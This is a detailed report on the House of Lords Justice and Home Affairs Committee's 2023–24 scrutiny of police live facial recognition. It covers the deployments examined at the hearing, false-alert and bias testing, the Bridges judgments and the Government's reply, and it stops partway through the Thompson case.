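# The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee's Scrutiny of Police Live Facial Recognition, 2023–24

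## The technology, the committee and the reasons for the inquiry

Live facial recognition (LFR) is software that compares people's faces, as they pass a camera, with a list of people the police are looking for. The first two forces to adopt it in England and Wales were the Metropolitan Police, which covers London and began trials in 2016–17, and South Wales Police, which bought a system before Cardiff hosted the Champions League football final in 2017. Parliament had passed no Act specifically allowing either force to use LFR. Both relied on common law powers, which come from court decisions and long practice.

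In December 2023 the Justice and Home Affairs Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held one public hearing on live facial recognition (LFR). Its chair, the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Hamwee, then sent its conclusions to the Home Secretary, James Cleverly, in a *Letter dated 26 January 2024*. The committee had found no clear legal foundation for LFR and no rigorous standards for its use, according to Parliament's press release, which the CCTV User Group (2024) reposted as *Lords Committee questions legality of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Ministers replied that a "comprehensive legal framework" already existed, as the trade magazine Computer Weekly reported in *Government dismisses Lords’ concerns over facial recognition*. On 4 December 2025, under a later government, the Home Office, the department responsible for policing, opened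 a consultation on proposals for a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition and a new oversight body.

The committee took only one morning of evidence on a practice that affects anyone who walks down a busy street. The cameras scan every face in range, and nearly all of those faces belong to people of no interest to the police.

### How live facial recognition works

A deployment starts with a watchlist, the set of images that the software compares with passing faces. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, described the routine to the committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Officers load the watchlist 24 hours beforehand, then park a van with signs on it in a busy place and point cameras at the people walking by. They delete the watchlist when the operation ends.

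The software finds each face in the video and keeps the best view of it, since people turn their heads and the light changes. It converts that view into a face template, a string of numbers that encodes the features the algorithm uses to tell faces apart. It also converts the watchlist images into templates, compares the new template with them, and produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces are.

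The system alerts an officer only when a score reaches a threshold that the force has set, and most scores do not. A lower threshold picks up more of the people on the watchlist, including those the camera captured poorly, but it also produces more false alerts, in which the person flagged is not the person on the watchlist. Both forces bought their software from NEC Software Solutions. Its head of strategy, Paul Roberts, told the committee that tests by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, had informed the threshold setting.

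An alert goes to an officer in the van and an officer on the street. The officer in the van sees the camera image and the watchlist image side by side on a large screen, along with the score, which shows whether the match only just cleared the threshold. The officer on the street gets the same material on a device like a smartphone. Each officer is supposed to judge independently whether the two faces belong to one person. If the officer on the street thinks they do, that officer talks to the person and asks who they are. Mark Travis, temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police, said that a match does not by itself justify an arrest. Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, argued that an alert does not even amount to reasonable suspicion, so anyone who stops and produces identification is co-operating voluntarily.

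When a face matches nobody, the system immediately and automatically deletes the image, and the officers in the van see passing faces only pixelated. Police and ministers strongly emphasised this deletion. Yeung did not think it solved the problem, because she considered the scan itself a prima facie violation of the privacy of everyone scanned, however briefly the data is kept.

Retrospective facial recognition makes the same kind of comparison after the event. An investigator takes a stored image, such as a still from CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone, and searches a police image database for the same face. Police run such a search on someone they have a reason to identify, whereas a live deployment scans a crowd. Chris Philp, then the policing minister, described both techniques in his *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches* (2023). He wrote that every force already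 used retrospective searches to some extent, and that he wanted forces to double their searches of the national database to more than 200,000 by May 2024. Roberts told the peers that his company supplies tools for measuring facial features in searches after an incident, but that officers in a live deployment have no time to use them because the person soon disappears among other people. The main check on the software in a live deployment is therefore the officer's own quick look at two pictures.

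### The committee and its 2022 report

The House of Lords set up the Justice and Home Affairs Committee in April 2021. Lords select committees take up specialist subjects, as UK Parliament explains in *Select Committees*, while most Commons select committees shadow government departments. The Lords committees draw on the expertise of their members, who have more time for such work than MPs. The members who questioned the police in 2023 included Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, and Baroness Chakrabarti, a former director of the civil liberties group Liberty.

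House of Lords committees have modest powers. Under the *Companion to the Standing Orders and Guide to the Proceedings*, a committee can send for "persons, papers and records", publish the evidence it takes, and report to the House, which may then debate the report. Witnesses usually attend voluntarily. A committee can issue a formal summons as a last resort, but it cannot compel members of the House of Commons to appear, and these include most ministers, among them Cleverly and Philp. The Government has undertaken to answer committee reports in writing, if possible within two months. A committee cannot change the law or give orders to a chief constable, but in practice it can oblige ministers to state their position in public.

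The committee's first inquiry lasted ten months and ended on 30 March 2022 with *Technology Rules?*, a report on artificial intelligence and other algorithmic tools in the justice system. The evidence led members to focus mostly on policing. According to the committee's press release, which Wired-Gov carried as *Technology used in the justice system is outpacing scrutiny and regulation*, they found "a new Wild West" there, with technologies developing faster than public awareness, government and legislation. More than 30 public bodies, initiatives and programmes had some part in governing these tools, and the committee could not establish who was responsible for what. Officers did not have to train before using the tools. Some users deferred to the output because they assumed the computer must be right. Hamwee compared this with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software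 led to the conviction of hundreds of innocent branch managers.

The committee proposed several interdependent reforms. Parliament would pass an Act containing general principles, and ministers would set minimum standards in detailed regulations under it. A new national body would test products against scientific standards and certify those that passed. Police forces could choose among certified products but could not introduce a tool without a certificate, according to UK Parliament's *Police use of advanced technologies must not undermine human rights* (2022). A compulsory register would let outsiders see which algorithms the police used and where. The Government already ran a voluntary scheme, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, in which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools on a standard form. The committee wanted to make it mandatory, with penalties for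 missing entries, according to *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*, from the technology law group SCL. The committee also asked for a duty of candour on the police, mandatory training and local ethics committees.

Parliament published the *Government Response to the Report "Technology rules?"* on 23 June 2022. Ministers rejected the committee's proposals for an Act, a national body, a register, a duty of candour and compulsory ethics committees, as Computer Weekly reported in *Government rejects Lords police tech inquiry recommendations*. They argued that "a comprehensive network of checks and balances" already existed, that certification could "create false confidence and be prohibitively costly", and that moratoriums would delay new equipment. They also pointed out that fingerprints and DNA had once been controversial. In their view, accountability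 was the responsibility of police and crime commissioners, whom voters in most areas elect to oversee their local force.

Members of the committee answered these arguments when the Lords debated the report on 28 November 2022. The website Parallel Parliament republishes the official record of the debate as *Technology Rules* (2022). Lord Hunt of Wirral, a Conservative, thought that commissioners lacked the expertise to supervise fast-moving technology and, given the turnout at some of their elections, the authority to do so. Hamwee responded to Kit Malthouse, an earlier policing minister, who had told the committee in January 2022 that the courts should test new police technology and that legislation would stifle innovation. She said that courts apply the law as it stands, and only when someone has the determination, emotional energy and money to bring a case. A judgment on one claimant's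 complaint is also not a systematic evaluation of a technology. Her point has some force for LFR, because the leading judgment, the Court of Appeal's 2020 ruling in the Bridges case, exists only because one Cardiff resident sued. On innovation, Hamwee held that standards help the companies that meet them, because forces and the public would trust certified products more, but neither side could easily prove its case.

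She had already told the then Home Secretary in a letter that the committee was "disheartened" by the response, and she said this word was the strongest she could politely use.

### The return to the subject in late 2023

On 29 October 2023 Philp sent his letter on facial recognition to chief constables and police and crime commissioners. He was "very supportive" of LFR in public places that attract large crowds, and assured the police that it had "a sound legal basis". He also wrote that the Government had committed £17.5 million, by the end of the financial year 2025–26, to a facial recognition system that could potentially search every image database the police can access. The committee opened its new work on 21 November. The timing suggests a connection, although the reason Hamwee gave at the hearing was that LFR had been an important part of the earlier inquiry and members wanted to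 pursue points they had identified then.

They also had a deadline, because members of Lords committees serve for three calendar years or parts of years under a rule the House agreed in October 2020 (debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2023). For anyone who had joined at the start in 2021, the third year was 2023. New members would take over on 31 January 2024, late enough for the existing ones to complete their work (Committee of Selection, *Minutes*, 2024). Lord Foster of Bath became chair that day (UK Parliament, *Lord Foster of Bath*). The outgoing committee therefore had about ten weeks, including Christmas.

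Parliament's website classes the committee's work, under the title *Live Facial Recognition*, as a "Non-inquiry session" rather than a full inquiry. On 12 December 2023 the committee questioned four witnesses together. Chiswick spoke for the Metropolitan Police and was also the national lead on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, which co-ordinates the forces. Travis was the senior officer responsible for the technology in South Wales. Roberts represented the supplier, and Yeung was the only academic. On 16 January 2024 members met representatives of the Welsh Government in private to discuss new technologies and the application of the law, and on 24 January they published a *Note of a private meeting held on 16 January 2024*. Hamwee's letter followed on 26 January. Computer Weekly noted in *Lords question legality of police facial recognition* that the committee had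 asked for an answer by 26 March. Parliament published the *Government’s response to the Committee’s letter of 26 January 2024* on 25 March, nearly two months after Hamwee had stopped being chair.

Hamwee closed the hearing by calling the inquiry "too short for the subject". Three of the four witnesses came from organisations that use or sell LFR. No minister, regulator or representative of a civil liberties group appeared. Outsiders also had little chance to contribute in writing. The committee announced the session only the day before, in *Committee launches an investigation into Live Facial Recognition* (2023), which did not invite written evidence. UK Parliament's *Live Facial Recognition*, the official record of the work, lists no call for evidence. Privacy International, a campaign group, and its co-signatories wrote separately to the Home Secretary on 18 January. Philp (2024) replied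 to them on 20 March that "a comprehensive legal framework" governed police use of the technology.

Most of the outside scrutiny of the police account came from Yeung, who gave evidence by video link. Lord Filkin asked her what future versions of the technology would require of regulators. The end of her answer was inaudible, but according to a footnote to the transcript, she wanted a specific legislative regime with clear and effective safeguards.

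Such limited evidence weakens some of the committee's findings more than others. Four people cannot establish how accurate the software is across many deployments or how Londoners feel about it, but one well-placed witness can say whether any Act of Parliament specifically authorises LFR. The committee's notice had not included that question among the likely topics, which were human interaction with the technology, procurement, accountability and transparency. Chakrabarti raised it anyway, second in the order of questions. When she suggested that there was no specific legislative authority, Chiswick replied, "No, there is not," and cited the Bridges judgments instead.

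## Four police deployments examined at the hearing

Hamwee began by asking the two forces how they decide where to use LFR and whom to look for. The police answered with recent examples from Croydon and Cardiff. Yeung then brought up Oxford Circus and Chakrabarti brought up Silverstone, and the police found both harder to defend.

### Croydon and Cardiff

Chiswick told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee about an operation the previous Thursday in Croydon, south London, to tackle serious and violent crime. Computer Weekly's *Police defend facial recognition target selection to Lords* gives the date as 7 December 2023. She said that Croydon had the highest murder rate that year and the most knife crime, and that its night-time economy brought violence against women and girls. A wider pre-Christmas police operation was already under way there. The watchlist covered violence, other serious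 offences and people wanted on a warrant. In the Met, an officer of at least superintendent rank must approve such a deployment, the same rank required for some covert surveillance.

Officers arrested seven people, for these reasons:

- suspected rape and burglary
- suspected robbery and drug supply
- suspected fraud
- a recall to prison over a robbery
- a missed court date for a motoring offence
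- having class A drugs
- criminal damage

Chiswick called all seven offences significant and said the police would not otherwise have found these people. She offered the peers no comparison with ordinary methods of tracing suspects to support the second claim.

The policing minister told the Commons on 16 January 2024 that two deployments in Croydon in December had produced 17 alerts, all accurate and all followed by an arrest. His letter to the Labour MP Jess Phillips, *Criminal Justice Bill* (Philp, 2024), corrected this to 30 alerts, one of them false, and 15 arrests. About half of the correct alerts therefore did not lead to an arrest. The letter does not explain why, but watchlists can include people the police want to find but not arrest, such as missing people.

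Travis gave the example of three large events in the summer of 2023 at the Principality Stadium in Cardiff, which he said holds about 60,000 people. South Wales Police aimed to identify anyone coming to commit terrorism, theft or offences against women and girls, as well as people it already wanted for past crimes. An assistant chief constable or someone more senior had to approve the deployment. Travis did not say how many images the watchlists held. When describing the force's general practice, he mentioned the categories of terrorism suspects, people with a history of sexual offending and high-risk missing people.

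He gave no separate results for the stadium. Over the whole year the force deployed LFR 14 times, arrested five people and identified ten "people of concern". Hamwee asked whether choosing a venue for the size of its crowd fitted the aim of finding dangerous people. Travis replied that a pop concert for young people might attract people who wanted to harm the audience, and that the cameras could deter them from coming. South Wales was therefore trying to protect an event, whereas the Met was looking for wanted people in a high-crime area. A South Wales deployment could succeed without any arrests.

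### Oxford Circus and Silverstone

Yeung pointed to a 2022 deployment at Oxford Circus, in London's main shopping district, with about 9,700 images on its watchlist. She wanted to know how the Met had decided that including each image was lawful, necessary and proportionate. The peers did not hear which officer had authorised the deployment or how many arrests it produced. Yeung said the Met's 2022 deployments together scanned 144,000 faces and led to eight arrests. She said none was for a serious crime and many were for shoplifting or minor drug offences.

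Chiswick said London's watchlists are large because the police are looking for a lot of offenders. The Oxford Circus list combined local groups, such as prolific shoplifters whom the shops were desperate to see caught, with broader categories, including murderers and rapists.

Chakrabarti gave the example of the Formula 1 weekend at Silverstone, for which South Wales Police lent its equipment to Northamptonshire Police. She said that Northamptonshire's chief constable had been looking for protesters, and that only 234 of the 790 people on the watchlist were wanted for arrest. Travis said that he had personally authorised the loan. His trained staff operated the equipment, but Northamptonshire chose the watchlist and had to judge whether the equipment's use was necessary and proportionate. He understood that Northamptonshire feared people would get somewhere they would endanger their own or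 others' lives. No one told the committee what the deployment had achieved.

South Wales had never used LFR at a protest, Travis said, and did not intend to do so routinely. He would consider it if protesters had said they intended to threaten life, and the watchlist would include only those people. Chakrabarti said his answer revealed a "patchwork" of different criteria around the country. Lord Beith, a Liberal Democrat, later asked whether a hostile state could use the system to find dissidents. Chiswick said that dissidents would not be on a watchlist unless the police wanted them for a crime. When Chakrabarti reminded her of Silverstone, Chiswick accepted that she could not rule it out, although the Met had no such category.

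### Categories or individuals

Both forces select watchlist images by category. Travis said that senior officers agree the criteria for each event, and the force then draws everyone in those categories from its systems. No officer considers each person individually. Chiswick said that the Met works in the same way. She had earlier told MPs that the Met also looks for wanted people who are likely to be in the area at the time. This condition is hard to reconcile with a list of 9,700 for Oxford Circus, unless the police assume that anyone wanted in London might pass through.

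Yeung objected to the method itself because the police did not evaluate each person. This "troubles me deeply", she said, arguing that in a liberal democracy the state must justify every decision to use its coercive power against an individual. She also asked whether officers on the street know why a face is on the list, since they should treat a missing person very differently from someone wanted for a serious crime. Roberts had partly answered this already by explaining that the alert shows which watchlist the image came from and any other information the force chooses to add, so an officer can at least learn the category.

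Yeung's objection is much stronger for some categories than for others. A court issues a warrant for a named person, so someone has already made an individual decision about everyone "wanted on warrant", but not necessarily about people the police list because of a past offence or a suspected plan to protest. The 556 people at Silverstone who were not wanted for arrest therefore illustrate her objection better than the shoplifters at Oxford Circus, if those shoplifters were wanted.

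The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a serious crime. Yeung said the range of people on the Met's watchlists did not match its public claim that it listed only those wanted for serious crimes. Chiswick replied that seriousness depends on the place. The Met consults residents and businesses before a deployment, and a retailer on Oxford Street considers repeated shoplifting and threats to staff serious. In its 2024 reply, as reported by Computer Weekly, the Government said that LFR focuses on the most serious crimes but can be used at the same time to look for people wanted for lesser offences. It cited the Divisional Court, which first heard the Bridges case and saw a potentially considerable public benefit in including everyone wanted on a warrant.

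Chiswick's answer is a reasonable way to set local priorities, but it does not work well as a legal limit. If worry among local businesses is enough to make an offence "serious", the term excludes very few offences.

Yeung's point that an alert does not create reasonable suspicion caused less disagreement. Travis compared the conversation that follows an alert to stopping a motorist. Chiswick said that if officers have the wrong person, a fingerprint or another check will show it and the person can go. Yeung answered that being singled out in public is stigmatising in itself, and that as a non-white woman she was very conscious that this does not affect everyone equally. Such a stop can also take time. Vickers reported in *MPs Urge Restrictions On Police Using Live Facial Recognition* that after a camera misidentified Shaun Thompson, police outside London Bridge station took about 30 minutes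 to let him go.

### False alerts

Baroness Henig, a Labour peer, had read that a system in a London shopping centre misidentified more than half of the people it picked out. She asked how accurate the police systems were. Travis told the Justice and Home Affairs Committee that South Wales had scanned 819,943 people in the past year with "zero errors". Chiswick reported two false alerts for the Met in 19 deployments, which led to 26 arrests. Chiswick said this was well below the rate of one false alert per 6,000 faces that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) had told the force to expect.

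That estimate comes from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which the Home Office funded. In July and August 2022, Tony Mansfield's team sent volunteers past the cameras at five real deployments, four in London and one in Cardiff. The team saved the video and later ran it through the NEC software against about 178,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a volunteer was false. At the software's default threshold of 0.6, 12 of roughly 4,000 passes (0.3%) set off a false alert.

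No force uses a watchlist of that size, and a shorter list offers fewer chances of a mistake, so Mansfield scaled the result down in proportion. The false alert rate falls to about one in 6,000 with 10,000 images, close to the size of the Met's lists, and to about one in 60,000 with 1,000 images, more typical of South Wales. At a threshold of 0.64, the software made no false alerts but recognised volunteers on a watchlist only 79% of the time. At 0.56, it recognised them 94% of the time but made more than four times as many false alerts as at 0.6.

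Applied to the 819,943 faces in South Wales, the two rates give:

- 819,943 ÷ 60,000 ≈ 14 false alerts
- 819,943 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 137 false alerts

South Wales reported no false alerts. The lower figure is the fairer comparison because the force uses shorter watchlists, but even with 14 expected, zero would almost never occur by chance. The estimate is probably too high for Cardiff. It rests on 12 false alerts involving seven people, none of them White, and White people made up less than half of the volunteers. When Mansfield adjusted the watchlist to match the people South Wales arrests, he estimated a rate below one in 100,000 for every ethnic group and gender he tested. That would mean at most about eight false alerts. The force may also have used a higher threshold or a shorter list, but Travis gave the peers neither figure.

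The Met also had fewer false alerts than Mansfield expected from his test. He predicted one or two per day of deployment with crowds like those in his study, but the Met had two in 19 deployments. Philp later confirmed that figure for the whole of 2023.

Henig asked what share of alerts were wrong, but the police replied with errors per face scanned. The two rates can differ greatly. South Wales identified only ten people of concern in the whole year, so 14 false alerts would have outnumbered them, even with an error rate of one in 60,000. In the two Croydon deployments, one alert in 30 was false, which is a good result on Henig's measure too.

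### Arrests per face scanned

Yeung thought that accurate matching was not enough. A system can work well in a test and still achieve little on the street, where officers have to turn an alert into a lawful arrest in a moving crowd. The number of arrests per face scanned is one rough measure of what a system achieves there.

The latest figures come from Croydon, where the Met tested fixed cameras between October 2025 and March 2026. It temporarily mounted them on lampposts and similar structures and monitored them remotely, with officers nearby to respond. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In 2023 Travis had told the peers that moving LFR from a vehicle to fixed infrastructure would be "a big step". The Met planned to introduce fixed cameras in the West End and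 Soho by the end of 2026.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales Police, 2023 | 819,943 | 5 | about 164,000 |
| Metropolitan Police, 2022 | 144,000 | 8 | 18,000 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, 2025–26 | about 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |

On this measure the Croydon cameras were about 60 times as productive as the South Wales deployments. Better software cannot explain most of that difference, since Mansfield had already found that the 2022 version recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. The choice of place and watchlist probably matters more. A list of people wanted for common offences, used on the streets where they live and shop, will produce more arrests than a list of possible terrorists used at a concert. The count of faces can also include the same person many times, because a Croydon commuter could pass the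 same lamppost every day for six months.

An arrest for rape and an arrest for a missed court date count equally in the ratio, which also excludes what happens to people after arrest. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says those arrested in the Croydon pilot included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault, but it does not break down all 173. The ratio also leaves out missed matches. At Mansfield's rate, the software misses about one listed person in nine, and in a real deployment nobody knows when this happens.

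In their 2024 reply to the committee, ministers rejected comparing faces scanned with arrests as a measure of LFR's value, arguing that the technology also disrupts and deters crime, Computer Weekly reported. This is a fair objection, especially for Cardiff, where deterrence was much of the purpose. But a low number of arrests could then mean either success or failure, and only separate evidence about crime could show which.

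The Croydon pilot offers a little evidence of deterrence. According to the Home Office, the Met reported that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The announcement gives no figures for similar areas without cameras, so it does not show how much of the fall the cameras caused. Even if the cameras deter crime, the police must still weigh the benefit of a deployment against the intrusion for it to be proportionate. The number of people scanned is a large part of that intrusion.

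### Racial bias in live and retrospective systems

Mansfield's 2023 study also tested the NEC software for ethnic bias. He found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups at a threshold of 0.6 or higher, and recommended that the police stay in that range where possible. Below 0.6, the errors fell disproportionately on Black people. At 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 Black, eight Asian and three White volunteers. Mansfield told MPs he believed the police had not used the thresholds at which bias appeared, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

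His finding at 0.6 is less reassuring than it may sound because only seven people had false alerts at that setting. All seven were Asian or Black, but the number was too small to establish a difference between groups.

Much worse results appeared on 4 December 2025 for a different system, the Cognitec software that police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory reported them in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The database holds about 19 million custody images, and forces search it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), released the same day, covered a test of Idemia software for a planned national matching service. Neither test covered the live cameras that the committee had examined.

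The laboratory reused the 2022 study's photographs of 401 volunteers. It searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the Cognitec software still returned a match above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The figure for Black women was 9.9%. A false match in such a search puts a person from the police's custody photographs on a list of possible suspects, which a trained operator and an investigator then have to check, whereas a false match in a live deployment might lead an officer to stop a passer-by. The Home Office said that these checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and that it had bought a new algorithm.

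The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it disappointing that no one had told the regulator, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked the Home Secretary in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) whether forces were still using the old algorithm and how many wrongful arrests had followed from facial recognition errors. It also asked whether the police had to use the new algorithm at settings where testers had found no significant bias, or whether this was optional. In November the Home Office said that forces could start to introduce the new algorithm in 2027.

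Settings also matter for live systems. In March 2026 the laboratory published a test of Apollo 4, live software from the company Corsight. Biometric Update reported the test after Essex Police had paused its LFR deployments over potential accuracy and bias risks. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) found one false alert in 5,700 faces with a watchlist of 18,000 images and a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale. Differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant at that threshold, which some forces had used in real deployments. A force could lower the threshold to catch more wanted people, but at 50 the differences were significant, and the group with the most false alerts had more than one per 1,000 faces, the maximum that the College of Policing's national guidance suggests for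 most deployments.

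## The January 2024 letter and the question of legal basis

Hamwee's letter to the Home Secretary, dated 26 January 2024, became public the next day. Conclusions and recommendations fill 11 of its 14 pages, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed*. The committee found that LFR lacked a clear legal foundation and rigorous standards, and that forces had no consistent approach to training officers in its use. The committee also acknowledged that LFR may be a valuable tool for catching criminals, according to The Independent's *Police widening use of live facial scanning with no clear legal grounds*.

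In a statement issued with the letter, Hamwee asked: "Does the use of LFR have a basis in law? Is it actually legal?" The answer depends on which of three things she meant:

- whether the police have a power to use LFR at all
- whether the rules limiting that power are clear enough to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life
- whether Parliament ought to legislate even if the courts are content with the existing law

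People on both sides of the debate confuse whether police have the power to use live facial recognition (LFR) with whether they use it lawfully. In December 2025 Lord Hogan-Howe, a former Metropolitan Police Commissioner, told the Lords that the Court of Appeal "has decided that the use of facial recognition is lawful" (Hansard, 2025). But in the Bridges case the court had ruled that South Wales Police used LFR unlawfully, although nobody in the appeal disputed that the force had the power to use it.

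### Bridges and the common law power

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, brought a claim against South Wales Police over two LFR deployments, with Liberty's support. On 21 December 2017 he was a few feet from an LFR van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area. The watchlists that day included 382 people wanted on warrants and 536 suspects, in effect everyone the force suspected of a crime. The police made two arrests there. On 27 March 2018 he was protesting outside a defence exhibition, where the police made no arrests. Bridges was not on any of the watchlists, but the force accepted that its cameras had recorded his face.

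Bridges's main argument was that the police needed a specific Act of Parliament before they could use LFR. The High Court rejected this argument in *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019). It began with the constable's common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which carries a power to take steps for that purpose. Courts had already allowed the police to photograph people in the street and keep information about them without a statute authorising it.

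In a 2015 Supreme Court case, Lord Sumption said the power does not cover "intrusive methods" of obtaining information, such as entering private property or committing an assault. The High Court judges took this to mean physical intrusion. Parliament had to authorise fingerprinting because it generally requires co-operation or force and could otherwise be an assault. LFR cameras don't touch anyone, so the judges found the common law "amply sufficient" for their use. For the watchlists, they pointed to the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which explicitly allows the police to take, keep and use photographs of people they arrest.

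The reasoning depends heavily on that narrow meaning of "intrusive". Elsewhere in the judgment, the judges held that LFR "goes much further than the simple taking of a photograph" because the software extracts biometric data from the face, and that it therefore interfered with Bridges's private life, even though the system discarded his data almost at once. Yet when they considered the police's power, they wrote that LFR was "no more intrusive than the use of CCTV in the streets". The two statements are consistent only if an intrusion on privacy does not count as an intrusion at common law.

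A higher court might disagree with the 2019 ruling that South Wales Police had the power to deploy LFR, but none has had to decide the question. Bridges lost on every ground in that case and did not dispute this point on appeal. The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) records it as "common ground" and says that the judges did not have to address it.

The police did not address this in their evidence to the peers. At the hearing, Chakrabarti referred to a Met diagram listing the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act. She said that these Acts constrain police powers rather than create them, and asked Chiswick where the power came from. Chiswick answered that the Met relied primarily on the common law, with "a complex patchwork of other laws" beneath it. Chiswick cited the Bridges judgments instead of a specific Act and said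 that both had found the common law sufficient, but only the 2019 judgment had done so. Forces still rely on the common law argument. For example, the British Transport Police's *LFR legal mandate* (2026) turns to the common law immediately after its introduction.

### What the Court of Appeal found wrong

Bridges won his appeal in August 2020 on three of his five grounds. The most important concerned the requirement in Article 8 that any interference with private life be "in accordance with the law". Under this test, the authorities must publish the rules, people must be able to foresee how the rules might affect them, and officials must not have so much discretion that the outcome depends on their will. A police force's own published policy can count as "law", so the rules do not have to be in an Act.

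The High Court had found enough rules in the Data Protection Act 2018, the Home Secretary's code of practice on surveillance cameras, and South Wales Police's own policies. The three appeal judges disagreed. They thought LFR was more serious than photography or CCTV, to which the force had compared it, because it was new and automated, processed data that the law classes as sensitive, and scanned large numbers of people of no interest to the police.

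The judges found two "fundamental deficiencies", which they called the "who" question (who could be on a watchlist) and the "where" question (where the cameras could go). One force document allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges said could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another document omitted the category. On location, the force could point only to a statement that it had tried the cameras at all types of event, from concerts to indoor arenas. This record of past use did not limit where officers could use them. Officers did not, for example, need reasonable grounds to expect people on the watchlist to be there.

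The second successful ground followed from the first. The Data Protection Act requires an assessment of the risks to people's rights, and South Wales Police had written its assessment on the basis that it was complying with Article 8. Since it was not, it had failed to assess those risks properly.

Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect groups such as women and ethnic minorities. The force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The Court of Appeal noted that there was no clear evidence of such bias, but the duty still required the force to make enquiries.

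Bridges lost on proportionality. The judges considered the potential benefits great and the effect on him negligible, and they refused to give that effect more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people. "It is not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote. This counts against Yeung's objection to the number of people scanned. But Bridges had complained about how particular deployments affected him, and the judges accepted that a court might properly weigh the effect on everyone in a challenge to a general policy. They also did not strictly need to decide the point, because they had already found the interference unlawful.

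South Wales Police did not appeal further. The judges left others to decide whether the new rules should be national or local, although they suggested some consistency between forces would be prudent. Bridges therefore required clearer published rules, but not an Act of Parliament.

### The committee's argument and the Government's reply

Hamwee challenged the police account of Bridges by contrasting it with the Court of Appeal's criticism of "fundamental deficiencies" and excessive discretion, in passages quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK House of Lords Calls For Legislation on Facial Recognition Tech*. She wrote that the findings were specific to that case and could not be "a clear basis for the use of LFR".

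This was a fair correction to Chiswick's evidence, but Hamwee was wrong to write that the Bridges appeal "turned on a narrow point on equalities". Equality was only one of the three successful grounds, and the finding on police discretion, which she quoted in the same letter, was neither narrow nor about equality. The appeal judges were also describing the rules of 2020. Hamwee acknowledged that forces had since updated their policies, so her quotation from the judgment could not by itself show that the rules were still inadequate in 2024.

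She argued for legislation independently of Bridges. "Whatever the practice, it requires a firm foundation in primary legislation," she wrote, adding that ministers should not wait for the courts to test the legality of LFR again. In her accompanying statement, she said police might soon link cameras to search a population as large as Greater London's, and that regulation had to anticipate this. She also called the UK "an outlier as a democratic state" in how quickly it was applying the technology, repeating a point Yeung had made at the hearing.

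Yeung made a more practical argument for legislation, telling the peers that it could make police decisions more straightforward. The police were trying hard to act responsibly, she said, but the law was very difficult to apply without expertise in human rights, and officers did not have enough guidance. As Computer Weekly pointed out, others had reached the same conclusion before the committee did, including a former biometrics commissioner, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and an independent legal review by the barrister Matthew Ryder. The Commons Science and Technology Committee had called for a moratorium in July 2019.

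Supporters of legislation often compare LFR with fingerprints and DNA, for which Parliament has passed specific laws, as The Record, a cybersecurity news site, noted in its report on the letter. The High Court explained in 2019 that the police needed those laws because taking a fingerprint or a swab could otherwise be an assault. But the committee wanted an Act mainly to set limits on LFR, and the court's explanation is not a reason against limiting a power the police already have.

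According to Computer Weekly, the Government's reply refers six times to a "comprehensive legal framework". Ministers said this consisted of common law powers, the 1984 Act, data protection, equality and human rights law, forces' own policies, and the College of Policing's national guidance, known as Authorised Professional Practice (APP). They described Bridges as a test case that had clarified the law, and said the police had since dealt with the problems it raised. They added that the APP now set out which categories of people could be on a watchlist and when forces could use LFR, and that independent testing of the software met the equality duty.

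This is a reasonable response to the Court of Appeal because it addresses "who", "where" and equality. It was still debatable whether the APP left officers too much discretion, and forces also had their own policies. Northamptonshire's watchlist for Silverstone had shown how much watchlists could differ between two forces.

The reply is weaker on whether Parliament should legislate. The College can rewrite the APP without a vote in either House, so MPs and peers have no direct say in who can be on a watchlist. Ministers could have made a better argument from the 2019 judgment, in which the High Court thought it neither necessary nor practical for legislation to specify exactly which offences justify putting someone on a watchlist. But the committee's 2022 proposal already allowed for this by leaving the detail to regulations.

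### Thompson and Carlo

The courts tested LFR again anyway. On 23 February 2024, four weeks after the letter, the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to an image of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. William Page of Birmingham Law School wrote on the legal blog Inforrm that the brother was on the watchlist while on bail on suspicion of inflicting grievous bodily harm on Thompson.

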